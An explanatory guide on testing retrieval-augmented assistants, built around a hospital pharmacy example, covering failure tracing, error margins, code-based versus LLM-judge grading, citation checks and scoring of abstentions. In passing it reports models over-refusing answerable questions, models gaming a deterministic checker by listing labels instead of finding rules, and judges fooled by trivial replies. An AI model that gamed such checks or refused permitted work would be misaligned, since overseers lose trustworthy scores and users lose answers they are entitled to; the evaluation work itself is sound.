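The TREC RAG Track separates searching from answering across many research groups. In 2025 it set 105 questions, each two or three sentences long. Upadhyay and colleagues describe three tasks that follow the stages of a grounded system:

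- In *retrieval*, a group returns a ranked list of 100 passages for each question. Assessors grade passages from 0 to 4, mainly by how many parts of the question they cover.
- In *augmented generation*, every group receives the same ranked list from the organisers and writes a cited answer from it.
- In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a group uses its own search and its own model, and cites passages by their identifiers in the shared corpus.

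A group that enters both answering tasks with the same model and prompt can attribute a difference between its scores to its search step. (Later sections cover how the track grades support and completeness.)

The organisers' list is good but not perfect. They merged the results of two search methods, reordered them with language models and kept the top 100 without first checking that those passages contained the answers, so a poor score in augmented generation can still reflect missing evidence. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, annotators marked the supporting documents, so testers can give an agent exactly those. Its experiments showed that agents could improve significantly with such ideal retrieval, which means imperfect search was holding them back.

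The 2025 track added a fourth task, in which groups submit their own relevance grades for passages. This task tests automatic graders instead of question-answering systems.

### Tracing 82 failures

Suppose the pharmacy tests 400 questions whose answers are in its corpus. A pharmacist has listed the passage required to answer each question, and the log shows whether the search step returned it.

| | Questions | Correct | Not correct |
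|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the needed passage | 340 | 306 (90%) | 34 |
| Search missed it | 60 | 12 (20%) | 48 (18 abstained, 30 wrong) |
| All | 400 | 318 (79.5%) | 82 |

Better search offers the larger gain. If the assistant answered the 60 missed questions as well as it answered the other 340, it would get 54 of them right instead of 12, raising its total to 360, or 90%. Perfect answering with the present search would correct the 34 failures in the top row, raising the total to 352, or 88%. These estimates are close enough that the choice can depend on how long each fix takes, since changing a prompt may take an afternoon and rebuilding an index may take weeks.

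The 30 wrong answers are a separate problem, because the assistant lacked the evidence and should have declined to answer. Teaching it to decline would leave the score at 79.5% but prevent 30 wrong replies from reaching the wards. The testers would then have to check the top row for new refusals.

The 12 correct answers need checking before they count as successes. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. The reasons included knowledge from training, lucky guesses on yes/no questions and mistakes by the judge. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist's list may be incomplete because another passage states the same limit. Such gaps can be large. When Khoeurn and colleagues traced the claims in 20 of MARO's answers, 24% rested on listed passages and 55% on other passages that the search had returned. They had picked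 answers that were more complete than a simpler system's, so the share resting on unlisted passages may be lower elsewhere.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they handle failed searches. Von Däniken and colleagues tested three small models on real Google queries with the same search method, and the models answered 23.9%, 24.2% and 24.3% correctly. When the search failed, Apertus declined 4% of the time, Gemma 38% and Qwen 51%. Von Däniken and colleagues also counted how often each model behaved as intended, either by answering correctly after a successful search or by declining after a failed one. Apertus did so on 16% of questions, Gemma on 41% and Qwen on 50%. By the same count, the pharmacy assistant behaves as intended on 306 + 18 = 324 questions, or 81%.

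These counts depend on what qualifies as a successful search. Von Däniken and colleagues counted a search as successful only if it returned every passage needed to answer the question. When a question needed two passages, the search returned exactly one of them about half the time. With a search method that combined keywords and embeddings, Qwen's answers were correct 24% of the time when the search returned neither passage, 49% when it returned one and 68% when it returned both.

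How testers define a successful search can change whether they blame the search or the answering step for a failure. A plain RAG system in the Korean study refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run. In about half of those refusals, the search had returned at least one needed passage, and Khoeurn and colleagues blame the system's strict instruction to refuse. But the search had returned all the needed passages in only one refusal per run, so a tester who required all of them would blame the search for nearly every refusal. Recording whether the search returned none, some or all of the needed passages for each question avoids having to choose between these definitions.

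### Supplying the passage by hand

The table shows where failures occur but does not prove what caused them. Questions for which the search step missed the needed passage may also be harder to answer, in which case the estimate of 54 correct answers is too high. To check, the testers rerun these 60 questions after manually replacing the lowest-ranked result in each prompt with the needed passage, which keeps the prompt about the same length.

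Suppose the assistant now answers 45 of the 60 correctly. The other 15 would need a fix to the answering step even if search were perfect. Some replies would change on any second attempt, so the testers also rerun the 60 questions without the added passage. If the assistant gets 15 right in that control run, the passage accounts for a gain of about 30 (45 minus 15) rather than 33 (45 minus 12).

The testers rerun the 34 failures in the top row differently, giving the assistant only the needed passage. If it then answers correctly, the other passages were probably misleading it, as version 6 did in Q17, and filtering out superseded guidelines may help more than a better model would. If it still fails, either it is misreading the passage or the grader is wrong.

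### How precise is the score?

The 400 questions are a sample of the thousands that nurses might ask, and a different 400 would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 80% on 400 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so here it is 80% plus or minus about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

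Estimates for subgroups are less precise. The 20% success rate on the 60 missed questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is another reason to treat the repair estimates as rough.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the pharmacy wrote ten questions about each of 40 guidelines, one badly converted PDF could spoil all ten answers about that guideline. If the ten answers for each guideline always passed or failed together, the test would contain only 40 independent observations, and the margin would grow to about 12 points. Miller gives a correction for such clusters. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per text, the correction tripled the standard error.

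Whether this margin applies depends on the claim being made. NIST's *New Report*, an introduction to the institute's 2026 guide to evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If the pharmacy cares only about these 400 questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and only the variation between trials remains. In both cases the margin leaves out the grader's own mistakes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding more questions does not average these out.

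### Comparing two assistants

Suppose a new version of the assistant answers 334 of the same 400 questions correctly, against 318 for the old one. The difference is 4 percentage points. If the testers treat the two scores as separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is about 5.4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Because both versions answered the same questions, the testers can compare them question by question. Suppose the new version fixed 26 failures and introduced 10. The standard error of a paired difference *d* is √((*c* − *d*²)/*n*), where *c* is the share of questions on which the two versions got different grades. Here *c* is 36/400 and *d* is 0.04, which gives a margin of 2.9 points, so the improvement is probably real. If the new version had fixed 56 failures and introduced 40, the scores would be the same but the margin would be 4.8 points, and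 the testers could not rule out chance. The harness therefore has to keep results for each question.

Detecting small differences takes a large test, even with pairing. In Miller's example, which uses fairly typical assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 questions.

### Repeated trials

A single run can mislead. Khoeurn and colleagues scored correctness from 0 to 2, and in their first run MARO scored 0.15 higher than the plain RAG system. In the next two runs its lead was 0.00 and 0.03. The average lead was 0.06, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.20. Most of the variation came from MARO, whose correctness scores changed between runs on 21 of the 100 questions, compared with three for the plain system.

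Averaging several trials per question reduces the noise from variation between trials. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a 164-question programming test, an unpaired comparison could detect a difference between a typical pair of models only if it was at least 11 points. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4.

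When testers run three trials on each of 400 questions, they should average the scores within each question and then compute the standard error from the 400 averages, because the 1,200 scores are not independent.

Repeated trials also measure reliability. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three trials is about 98%, but that figure is little use to a nurse who asks once and acts on the reply.

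The 42% figure is correct only if the assistant has the same 75% chance of answering each question correctly. If it always answers the same three quarters of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, it gets 75% of the questions right in all three trials. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged roughly 83%, but the models were more consistent on individual questions in one set than in the other. The pharmacy should therefore count directly how many questions the assistant gets right in all three trials.

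A model's temperature controls the randomness of its wording. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the variation, unless the assistant will also run at zero in use. If the assistant normally answers a question correctly in 60% of trials, it may answer correctly every time in a test at temperature zero, but nurses will still receive a wrong answer 40% of the time.

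## Which properties can code check, and why is code preferred where safety is at stake?

Code can check a property when the harness has something to compare the reply with. The pharmacy's harness has the corpus, a log of every search, a register of guideline versions, the hospital's access list and a test copy of the ordering system, so code can check much of what the assistant does. Anthropic recommends using deterministic graders wherever they are sufficient and LLM judges for the rest. The reasons for preferring code are strongest when an error could hurt someone.

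### Citations and quotations

The simplest check takes the passage identifier from a citation and looks it up in the corpus, to see whether the passage exists, and in the trial's log, to see whether the search returned it. If a passage exists but the search never returned it, the model cited something it had not read in that trial.

Systems that cite web addresses need this check most. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten models and research agents with web search. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so they probably never existed. In total, 5–18% of the cited addresses were dead, including those of pages that once existed but have since gone offline. *GhostCite* (2026) asked models for academic references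 and found that 50.29% of 331,809 citations were invalid. Manual checks confirmed its automatic verifier's verdicts on all 400 sampled "valid" citations and 392 of 400 sampled "invalid" ones.

Rao and colleagues also released an 83-line link checker. When three models could call it while answering, the share of dead links in their final answers fell from 5–16% to below 1%. But the checker returned "unknown" for 10–20% of addresses, often because a paywall or a block on automated visitors stopped it. Most of those pages existed, so a harness that counted "unknown" as a failure would have rejected many good citations.

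Retrieval from a known corpus rules out invented web addresses, but the pharmacy still needs the lookup if its model writes out passage identifiers, because the model can write one that doesn't exist.

To check a quotation, code normalises the quotation and the passage in the same way, then searches for the quotation in the passage. Normalising usually means ignoring capitals, collapsing spaces and line breaks, and treating curly and straight quotation marks as the same. Stripping all punctuation goes too far, because it turns "4.0 mg" into "40 mg".

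Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used such a check on answers drawn from four clinical guidelines. It accepts an exact match, a match after normalisation, or a quotation with an ellipsis in the middle. Legal quotations need extra rules. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) includes instructions to treat only words inside quotation marks as quoted, and to leave words with a bracketed letter, such as "[W]here", out of the search because the original has a different first letter.

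String search can also find errors that LLM judges overlook. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, changed the page numbers in real legal citations and gave fourteen model configurations the text of the wrong page. On court opinions, the models flagged only 37–61% of these citations. They tended to accept the wrong page if it was on the right topic. If the citing sentence quotes the opinion, a string search would show whether the quoted words are on the page.

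### Numbers, dates and permissions

To check a dose, code extracts the number and unit, converts the dose to a common unit and compares it with the limit. Storing doses as whole micrograms is safer because computers hold fractions such as 0.04 only approximately.

To check that a source is current, code finds the version of the cited passage in the register and tests whether the question's date falls between that version's start and end dates. This check relies on an accurate register. If nobody recorded that version 7 had replaced version 6, the code will keep passing version 6.

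The permission check compares the user's role with the access list. It should cover every passage in the prompt as well as those cited, because an assistant can repeat the contents of a restricted file without citing it.

Private data are harder to define. Patient numbers, telephone numbers and dates of birth have recognisable formats, so code can search for them. Testers can also plant invented patients in the test records and search the replies for their names and details. Neither method would catch a description that identifies a patient indirectly, such as "the retired teacher in bed 12".

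### Escalations and changed records

The assistant should message the on-call pharmacist about some questions, such as one reporting that a patient has taken too much zelmoprane. In a test, each question is labelled by whether it requires escalation, and code checks the log for the message. The code should fail the assistant if a required message is missing or if it escalates an ordinary question. Live questions have no labels, so a check on the ward would need a list of trigger phrases, which might miss a report such as "she swallowed the whole box".

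If the assistant reports that it has put a hold on an order, code checks this by querying the ordering system. The code should also compare the system's state before and after the trial, in case the assistant held the right order but changed another by mistake.

### A dose check in pseudocode

The check is much easier to write if the assistant fills in a short form alongside its prose, with fields for the amount, unit, period, passage and quotation:

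```
check_dose(reply, question, log):
    rule  = limits[question.medicine, question.patient, question.date]
    dose  = to_micrograms(reply.amount, reply.unit)
    quote = normalise(reply.quote)

    if dose is unreadable:                  return REVIEW
    if dose != rule.dose
       or reply.period != "day":            return FAIL "amount"
    if reply.passage not in log.passages:   return FAIL "not retrieved"
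    if reply.passage != rule.passage:       return FAIL "wrong source"
    if quote is empty
       or quote not in normalise(text[reply.passage]):

return FAIL "quotation"
    if reply.prose mentions another dose:   return REVIEW
    return PASS
```

The `limits` table holds the 40 mg figure and the identifier of version 7's dosing passage, which a pharmacist has checked against the guideline. Replies of "60 mg a day" and "40 mg per dose" both fail on amount. The code also finds a second dose in "40 mg a day, or 60 mg if symptoms persist" and in "40 mg a day, reduced from 60 mg in version 6". The first reply is dangerous and the second is fine, but the code can't distinguish them, so it sends both for review.

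The test for an empty quotation is necessary because most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every other string. Without the test, a reply with no quotation would pass.

### The case for code

That bug shows the main advantage of code, which is that people can find and fix its errors. Once a developer notices that blank quotations pass, they can reject all of them with one more line of code and add a blank quotation to the grader's permanent tests. A developer can also reword a judge's prompt after an error, but the new wording may change the judge's verdicts on unrelated replies.

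Code gives the same verdict every time it checks the same reply against the same stored data. If the score changes between two runs, the cause is the assistant, the rule or the data, and the harness has a version number for each.

A hospital's safety committee can read a rule written in code before approving it. If a wrong dose later reaches a ward, the committee can find which line allowed it. The committee can also read an LLM judge's prompt, but can't tell from it what verdict the model will give.

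Persuasive wording has no effect on the dose check, because the code compares only a few fields and the doses it finds in the prose. LLM judges lack this protection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which judges approved a response consisting only of a colon.

The two kinds of grader also tend to make different mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker for mathematics rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge on the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. This is a single comparison on short mathematical answers, and stronger judges do better. But where accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one, as in the pharmacy, the rule-based checker's errors are preferable.

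### When dangerous answers are rare

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers and 100 of them are dangerous. A judge misses 10% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, which most teams would consider good performance.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |

Fewer than a third of the flags are correct, because the judge wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless answers. Someone has to read all 288 flagged answers to find the 90 dangerous ones, and ten dangerous answers still reach the wards. The share of correct flags falls as the assistant improves. With only 10 dangerous answers in 10,000, the same judge would flag about 209, of which nine would be dangerous.

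Running code first reduces the misses. Suppose 70 of the 100 dangerous answers contain a wrong dose or cite a superseded guideline, and the code catches all 70 without flagging any harmless answer. The judge then catches 27 of the remaining 30 and misses three instead of ten. People still have to read the 225 answers the judge flags, because its 198 false alarms remain.

Adding a second judge usually helps less than the error rates suggest, because judges' errors usually aren't independent. If they were, two judges that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

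### Blocking a release

Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders: a weighted score with a threshold, a rule that every grader must pass, and a mixture of the two. The mixture suits the pharmacy, where scores for completeness and similar qualities can be averaged, but a single failed safety check should be enough to block a release.

Averaging hides rare failures. Suppose a new version passes six safety checks on all 400 test questions but fails a seventh on eight of them, each time showing the nurse a file the nurse has no right to see. Its average over the seven checks is still 99.7%. If it also writes more complete answers, its overall score may well rise, even though no hospital would accept eight privacy breaches for the sake of better answers.

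A strict gate works only if the check rarely raises a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, it will flag about eight of 400 even when the assistant has made no mistakes, and the chance that it flags none is about 0.03%. A gate that allows no flags would therefore block practically every release. A code-based check that wrongly fails one answer in 10,000 would let a faultless version through about 96% of the time. For a judge, a workable gate would require a pharmacist to read and clear every flag.

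The gate also needs a rule for crashes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four math-grading programs on correct answers written in different notations. One program crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the answers and accepted all the rest. If a harness counts only explicit failures, an answer that crashes the permission check goes through. A safety check that returns no verdict should block the release until someone has looked at it.

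### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose the new version then passes every safety check in 300 trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 10,000 answers a month, an assistant with this perfect test record could still produce nearly 100 dangerous answers.

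The upper limit after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, so the pharmacy would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower it to 0.1%.

The trials also have to be independent. In *VeRA* (2026), experts audited 209 automatically generated mathematics problems and found no errors, which gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate. But some problems came from the same template and might share a fault, and counting each of the 149 templates once raises the limit to 2.0%. Similarly, if the pharmacy's 300 trials are 100 questions asked three times each, and the assistant treats a question the same way every time, the limit is about 3%.

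Code helps here because it takes little enough compute to run on every live answer before the nurse reads it. For errors that the check covers, the pharmacy then doesn't have to estimate from a sample how many wrong doses will get through, but other kinds of dangerous answers still pass.

### Where deterministic checks fail

A deterministic check can make the same mistake every time. One program in Xin's audit accepts numbers within 0.01% of the reference answer, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a similar fault in its verifier, which accepted two circuit measurements that were one unit off because both fell within its relative tolerance. An error of one unit in 10,000 is harmless for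 most doses but not for a batch number, so each quantity needs its own tolerance. Repeating the test won't reveal the fault because the verdict never varies, so someone has to test the checker on answers known to be wrong.

Code also rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human grades on 1,288 short answers from eight models. The correlation was 0.22 for exact matching, 0.40 for a measure of shared words and 0.85 for the best LLM judge. One model had no exact matches, partly because it wrote "93.5%" where the key had "93.5". In *ListQA* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, more often than a word-overlap threshold did.

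These results are evidence against naive string matching more than against code in general. A checker that parses numbers would accept "93.5%", and the pharmacy's form avoids most wording problems. Xin found that spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one program's wrongful rejections, and those errors are easy to fix. But checkers wrongly reject more answers as the answers become less formulaic. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. A check of that quality on free prose would fail so many good replies that people would start to ignore it.

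The most serious objection is that code often tests a proxy for the property that matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models had to infer a general rule from examples. The checker was deterministic and worked as written, but it tested only the labels the models predicted. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

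A quotation check has the same weakness, because a real quotation can still mislead. Suppose version 7 says, "Doses above 40 mg a day are not recommended." The quotation "Doses above 40 mg a day are … recommended" would pass a check that allows ellipses, because both fragments appear in the passage in the right order. The pharmacy could forbid ellipses in dosing quotations, but a complete sentence from version 7 that describes the old limit could still mislead a nurse.

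Even honest quotations often prove less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Nearly all the others had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share rose to 85.1%, so the model had mostly quoted too little and not made things up. A dashboard that showed only the 98% would give a very flattering picture. (A later section covers how well judges assess support.)

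### Putting code around a narrow question

Some safety properties depend on meaning. A string search can't establish whether a reply discourages a nurse from calling a doctor, or whether "60 mg if symptoms persist" offers a dose or warns against it. A critic could conclude that the dangerous cases still need a judge and that code handles only the easy ones.

Code can make the judge's task much smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' design, code splits the answer into sentences, and a model picks out those that make clinical claims. Code then confirms that each claim has a citation and that its quotations are genuine. After these checks, a judge receives only the question, the claim and its quotations, and decides how far the quotations support the claim.

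The pharmacy can use the same method for the two replies that its dose check sent for review. The judge receives the sentence with the second dose and one question: "Does this sentence present 60 mg as a daily dose that an adult may take now?" It must answer yes, no or unknown. Anthropic recommends offering "unknown" so that a judge without enough information doesn't have to invent a verdict. Code turns "yes" into a failure and "no" into a pass, and sends "unknown" or a malformed answer to a pharmacist. The judge receives only replies that have passed every other line of the check, so it can't overturn a failure the code found.

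Narrowing the question reduces the judge's errors but doesn't eliminate them. When Verma explicitly told the models to verify support on the cited page, they caught 10–28 percentage points more of the wrong page numbers in court opinions, but they also flagged more valid citations. Some bad replies would also pass without reaching the judge. For example, "half as much again as the usual maximum" contains no number for the code to find, so a reply with that phrase and a correct form attached would pass. The pharmacist should therefore read a random sample of passes as well as the replies sent for review.

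### Building documents from known facts

Code needs an answer key, and for real documents someone has to compile one by reading them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduces RIKER, a method that creates the answers before the documents. A program fills a database with invented people, properties and contracts, then uses those facts to write leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from templates. No language model helps write the documents, and the database supplies the correct answer to every question.

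The same invented people appear across all three kinds of document, so the questions can be fairly demanding. A database query gives the right total for "How many leases does this owner have?" Other questions are about people who appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer must be invented. The questions include a required format, such as "Reply with only the number", and code scores the replies by matching text, numbers or sets of items.

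Roig tested 33 models this way, without human labelling or a judge. Finding facts and refusing to invent them were separate abilities. In a test with 150 ordinary questions and 150 about missing information, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of the ordinary questions correctly but invented answers to 17.3% of the others. GLM-4.5 answered 96.7% of the ordinary questions correctly and invented answers to 2.1% of the others.

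The method can also produce a new set of documents whenever an old set might have leaked into training data. Across four sets built to the same specification, the scores of three stronger models varied by at most 2.5 points, and a weak model's scores varied by 6.1.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a follow-up, tested 35 models on many more questions. With about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, the lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested exceeded 10%.

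The two studies also show how little a clean record can mean. In the first, GLM-4.5 invented nothing at 32,000 tokens, but that test had only about eleven questions on missing information, each asked eight times. In the follow-up, it invented answers to 1.6–1.9% of such questions at the same length. (The temperature was zero this time instead of 0.4.)

RIKER's results don't transfer directly to a system like the pharmacy's. Roig pasted the whole corpus into the prompt, so the experiments didn't test search. The documents were in English, had no scanning errors and didn't contradict one another, whereas the pharmacy's worst problem is two guidelines that disagree. But the pharmacy could borrow the method. A program could write an old and a new guideline for each medicine from a table of invented medicines, limits and dates, and code could then use the table to look up which limit was in force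 on any day. A low score on those guidelines would be a good reason to keep the assistant off the wards, though a high score wouldn't prove that it can handle the hospital's real ones.

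## How should declining to answer be scored?

In the pharmacy's 400-question test, the pass rate counts the 18 abstentions after failed searches as failures, just like the 30 wrong answers. But wrong answers are more dangerous, because a nurse who reads a wrong dose may give it but will phone a pharmacist after reading that the guidelines don't cover a question.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing can never lower the score. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models still invent facts, since developers tune and select models by such scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still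 earn a point when the search finds no clear answer.

Accuracy can be misleading when models differ in how often they decline. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions). The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had apparently trailed because it declined more often rather than because it knew less.

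### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solves for the penalty:

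*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2). An answer with a 75% chance of being correct earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as declining.

Suppose we ask two systems the same 100 questions. System A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. System B gets 57 right and 3 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
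| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 70 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 30 |

At *t* = 0.75, A does worse than a system that declines every question, which would score 0. A gave 40 more answers than B, with 13 more right and 27 more wrong. Since 13 out of 40 is 32.5%, A outscores B only when *t* is below 0.325.

Testers who dislike negative scores can give *t* points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A then scores 70 and B scores 57 + 0.75 × 40 = 87. This only shifts and rescales the scores, so the ranking is the same at any given threshold.

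Penalties make scores noisier. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points on A's accuracy but about 36 points on its score of −20, so a pharmacy that sets a high threshold needs more test questions.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A grader shouldn't penalise something the task never mentioned, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. In their 2026 paper, they tried this on SimpleQA with four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also tested a safeguard: the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree.

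When the prompt didn't state the rule, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its average score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. A team that measured only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the prompt did state the rule, a version of the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. At a penalty of zero, this version picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

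Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard they still answered too often, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Setting one is easier for the pharmacy, which writes the assistant's standing instructions and can use the same threshold in the test and on the wards.

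### Writing questions the corpus can't answer

A balanced question set needs some questions that the corpus can't answer, or the test can't show whether the assistant declines when it should.

One way to make a question unanswerable is to remove the evidence. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about invented companies and products. They reused all 54 without the passages that held the answer, leaving only passages on related subjects. For six more questions, they edited the evidence so that it contradicted itself or broke off partway. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly deletes everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

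Removing a passage is riskier in a real corpus because another passage may state the same fact. If the pharmacy deletes version 7's dosing passage, the adult limit may still appear in a summary table. Version 6's passage also remains, so the deletion is a good test of whether the assistant declines or falls back on 60 mg.

A question can also be unanswerable because it asks about something that doesn't exist. For example, "Why does version 7 forbid zelmoprane with milk?" has no answer if version 7 says nothing about milk. As with other false assumptions, a reply must correct this one to pass, so a bare "I don't know" should fail.

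Near-miss documents are harder for the assistant because they look as if they contain the answer. *InfoMem* (2026), a study of models that read long documents, creates them by having a language model rewrite the original passage. The rewrite keeps the topic, style and structure but changes the key facts so that the passage no longer supports the accepted answer. *InfoMem* uses these passages as distractors, but an abstention test needs a different kind of change. If the rewrite turns 40 mg into 50 mg, the passage still answers the question, but incorrectly. The pharmacy should instead change what the figure refers to, for example by making it the limit for an injection when the nurse asks about tablets.

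Someone then has to check that the answer is missing. Itai and colleagues had two of their three question writers independently review every item. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist should search the whole corpus, not just the passages the assistant retrieved. It also helps to run several models on the questions and read any specific answer that cites a passage, because the passage may contain the answer.

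Even standard datasets accidentally include questions that can't be answered from the supplied text. Joren and colleagues examined only the questions labelled answerable in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require several facts. Their judge rated the supplied text insufficient for 55.4% of them. When the text was insufficient, models from 2024 gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

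### Recognising an abstention

Code can easily recognise an abstention if the assistant's reply format has a field for it. Searching free prose for "I don't know" is less reliable, because a model can decline in many other ways, or decline and then answer. Khoeurn and colleagues put replies that decline and then answer in a separate category, called a hedge, and note that most benchmarks treat abstention as all or nothing.

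An LLM judge can handle varied wording, but its results depend heavily on how its prompt defines abstention. The judge prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions, along with replies that point out a problem in the question. *AbstentionBench* also counts replies that communicate caveats. Under either definition, "I'm not certain, but the maximum for a child is probably 20 mg" could pass as an abstention, even though a nurse could still act on the 20 mg.

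The pharmacy needs a stricter rule, in which any reply that offers a dose for the patient in question counts as an answer, whatever its caveats. If the form and the prose contain no dose and the abstention field is filled in, code can record an abstention. The reply "The guidelines give no maximum for children; the adult maximum is 40 mg" contains a dose but properly declines the question. Code can send a reply like that to a judge that is asked only, "Does this reply offer a maximum dose for a child?"

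### Declining too often

An assistant that declines everything never gives a wrong dose, and is useless. Testers therefore have to count needless abstentions as well. Itai and colleagues measured both errors in 15 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The prompt told each model to say so when the passages lacked the evidence. These figures average the Japanese test and its English translation:

| Model | Correct on unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions |
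|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the 15 models at declining unanswerable questions, but it also declined a quarter of the answerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both counts, so it had trouble telling the two kinds of question apart, rather than just being more or less cautious than the others. The models date from 2025 and the test is small. On the same 54 answerable questions, Claude Sonnet 4 needlessly declined 14.8% in Japanese and 37.0% in English.

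Some needless abstentions come from how the builders prepare the documents. When Itai and colleagues split large tables across several passages and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to extract the data, often declining to answer even though all the evidence was there. A hospital with long dosing tables should expect the same problem.

*Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decline and explain what is missing, reports that stronger reasoning models did not consistently do better on unanswerable questions.

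*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) uses three measures that help distinguish the errors. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. System A has 100% coverage and 30% risk, while B has 60% coverage and 5% risk. The third measure, abstention F1, combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of questions calling for abstention on which the system abstained. A system can't get a high F1 by declining everything unless nearly every question calls for it.

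The pharmacy's assistant abstained 18 times after failed searches. These abstentions count as needless for the assistant as a whole because the corpus contained the answers, but the testers should record the search step as the cause.

If needless abstentions cause real delays, the pharmacy can also penalize them. Suppose each one loses half a point and a wrong answer still loses 3. When the answer is certainly in the corpus, answering now has the higher expected score above 62.5% confidence instead of 75%. If all 100 questions in the earlier example were answerable, B's score would fall from 48 to 28, still well above A's −20. Google's FACTS benchmark goes further and disqualifies evasive answers.

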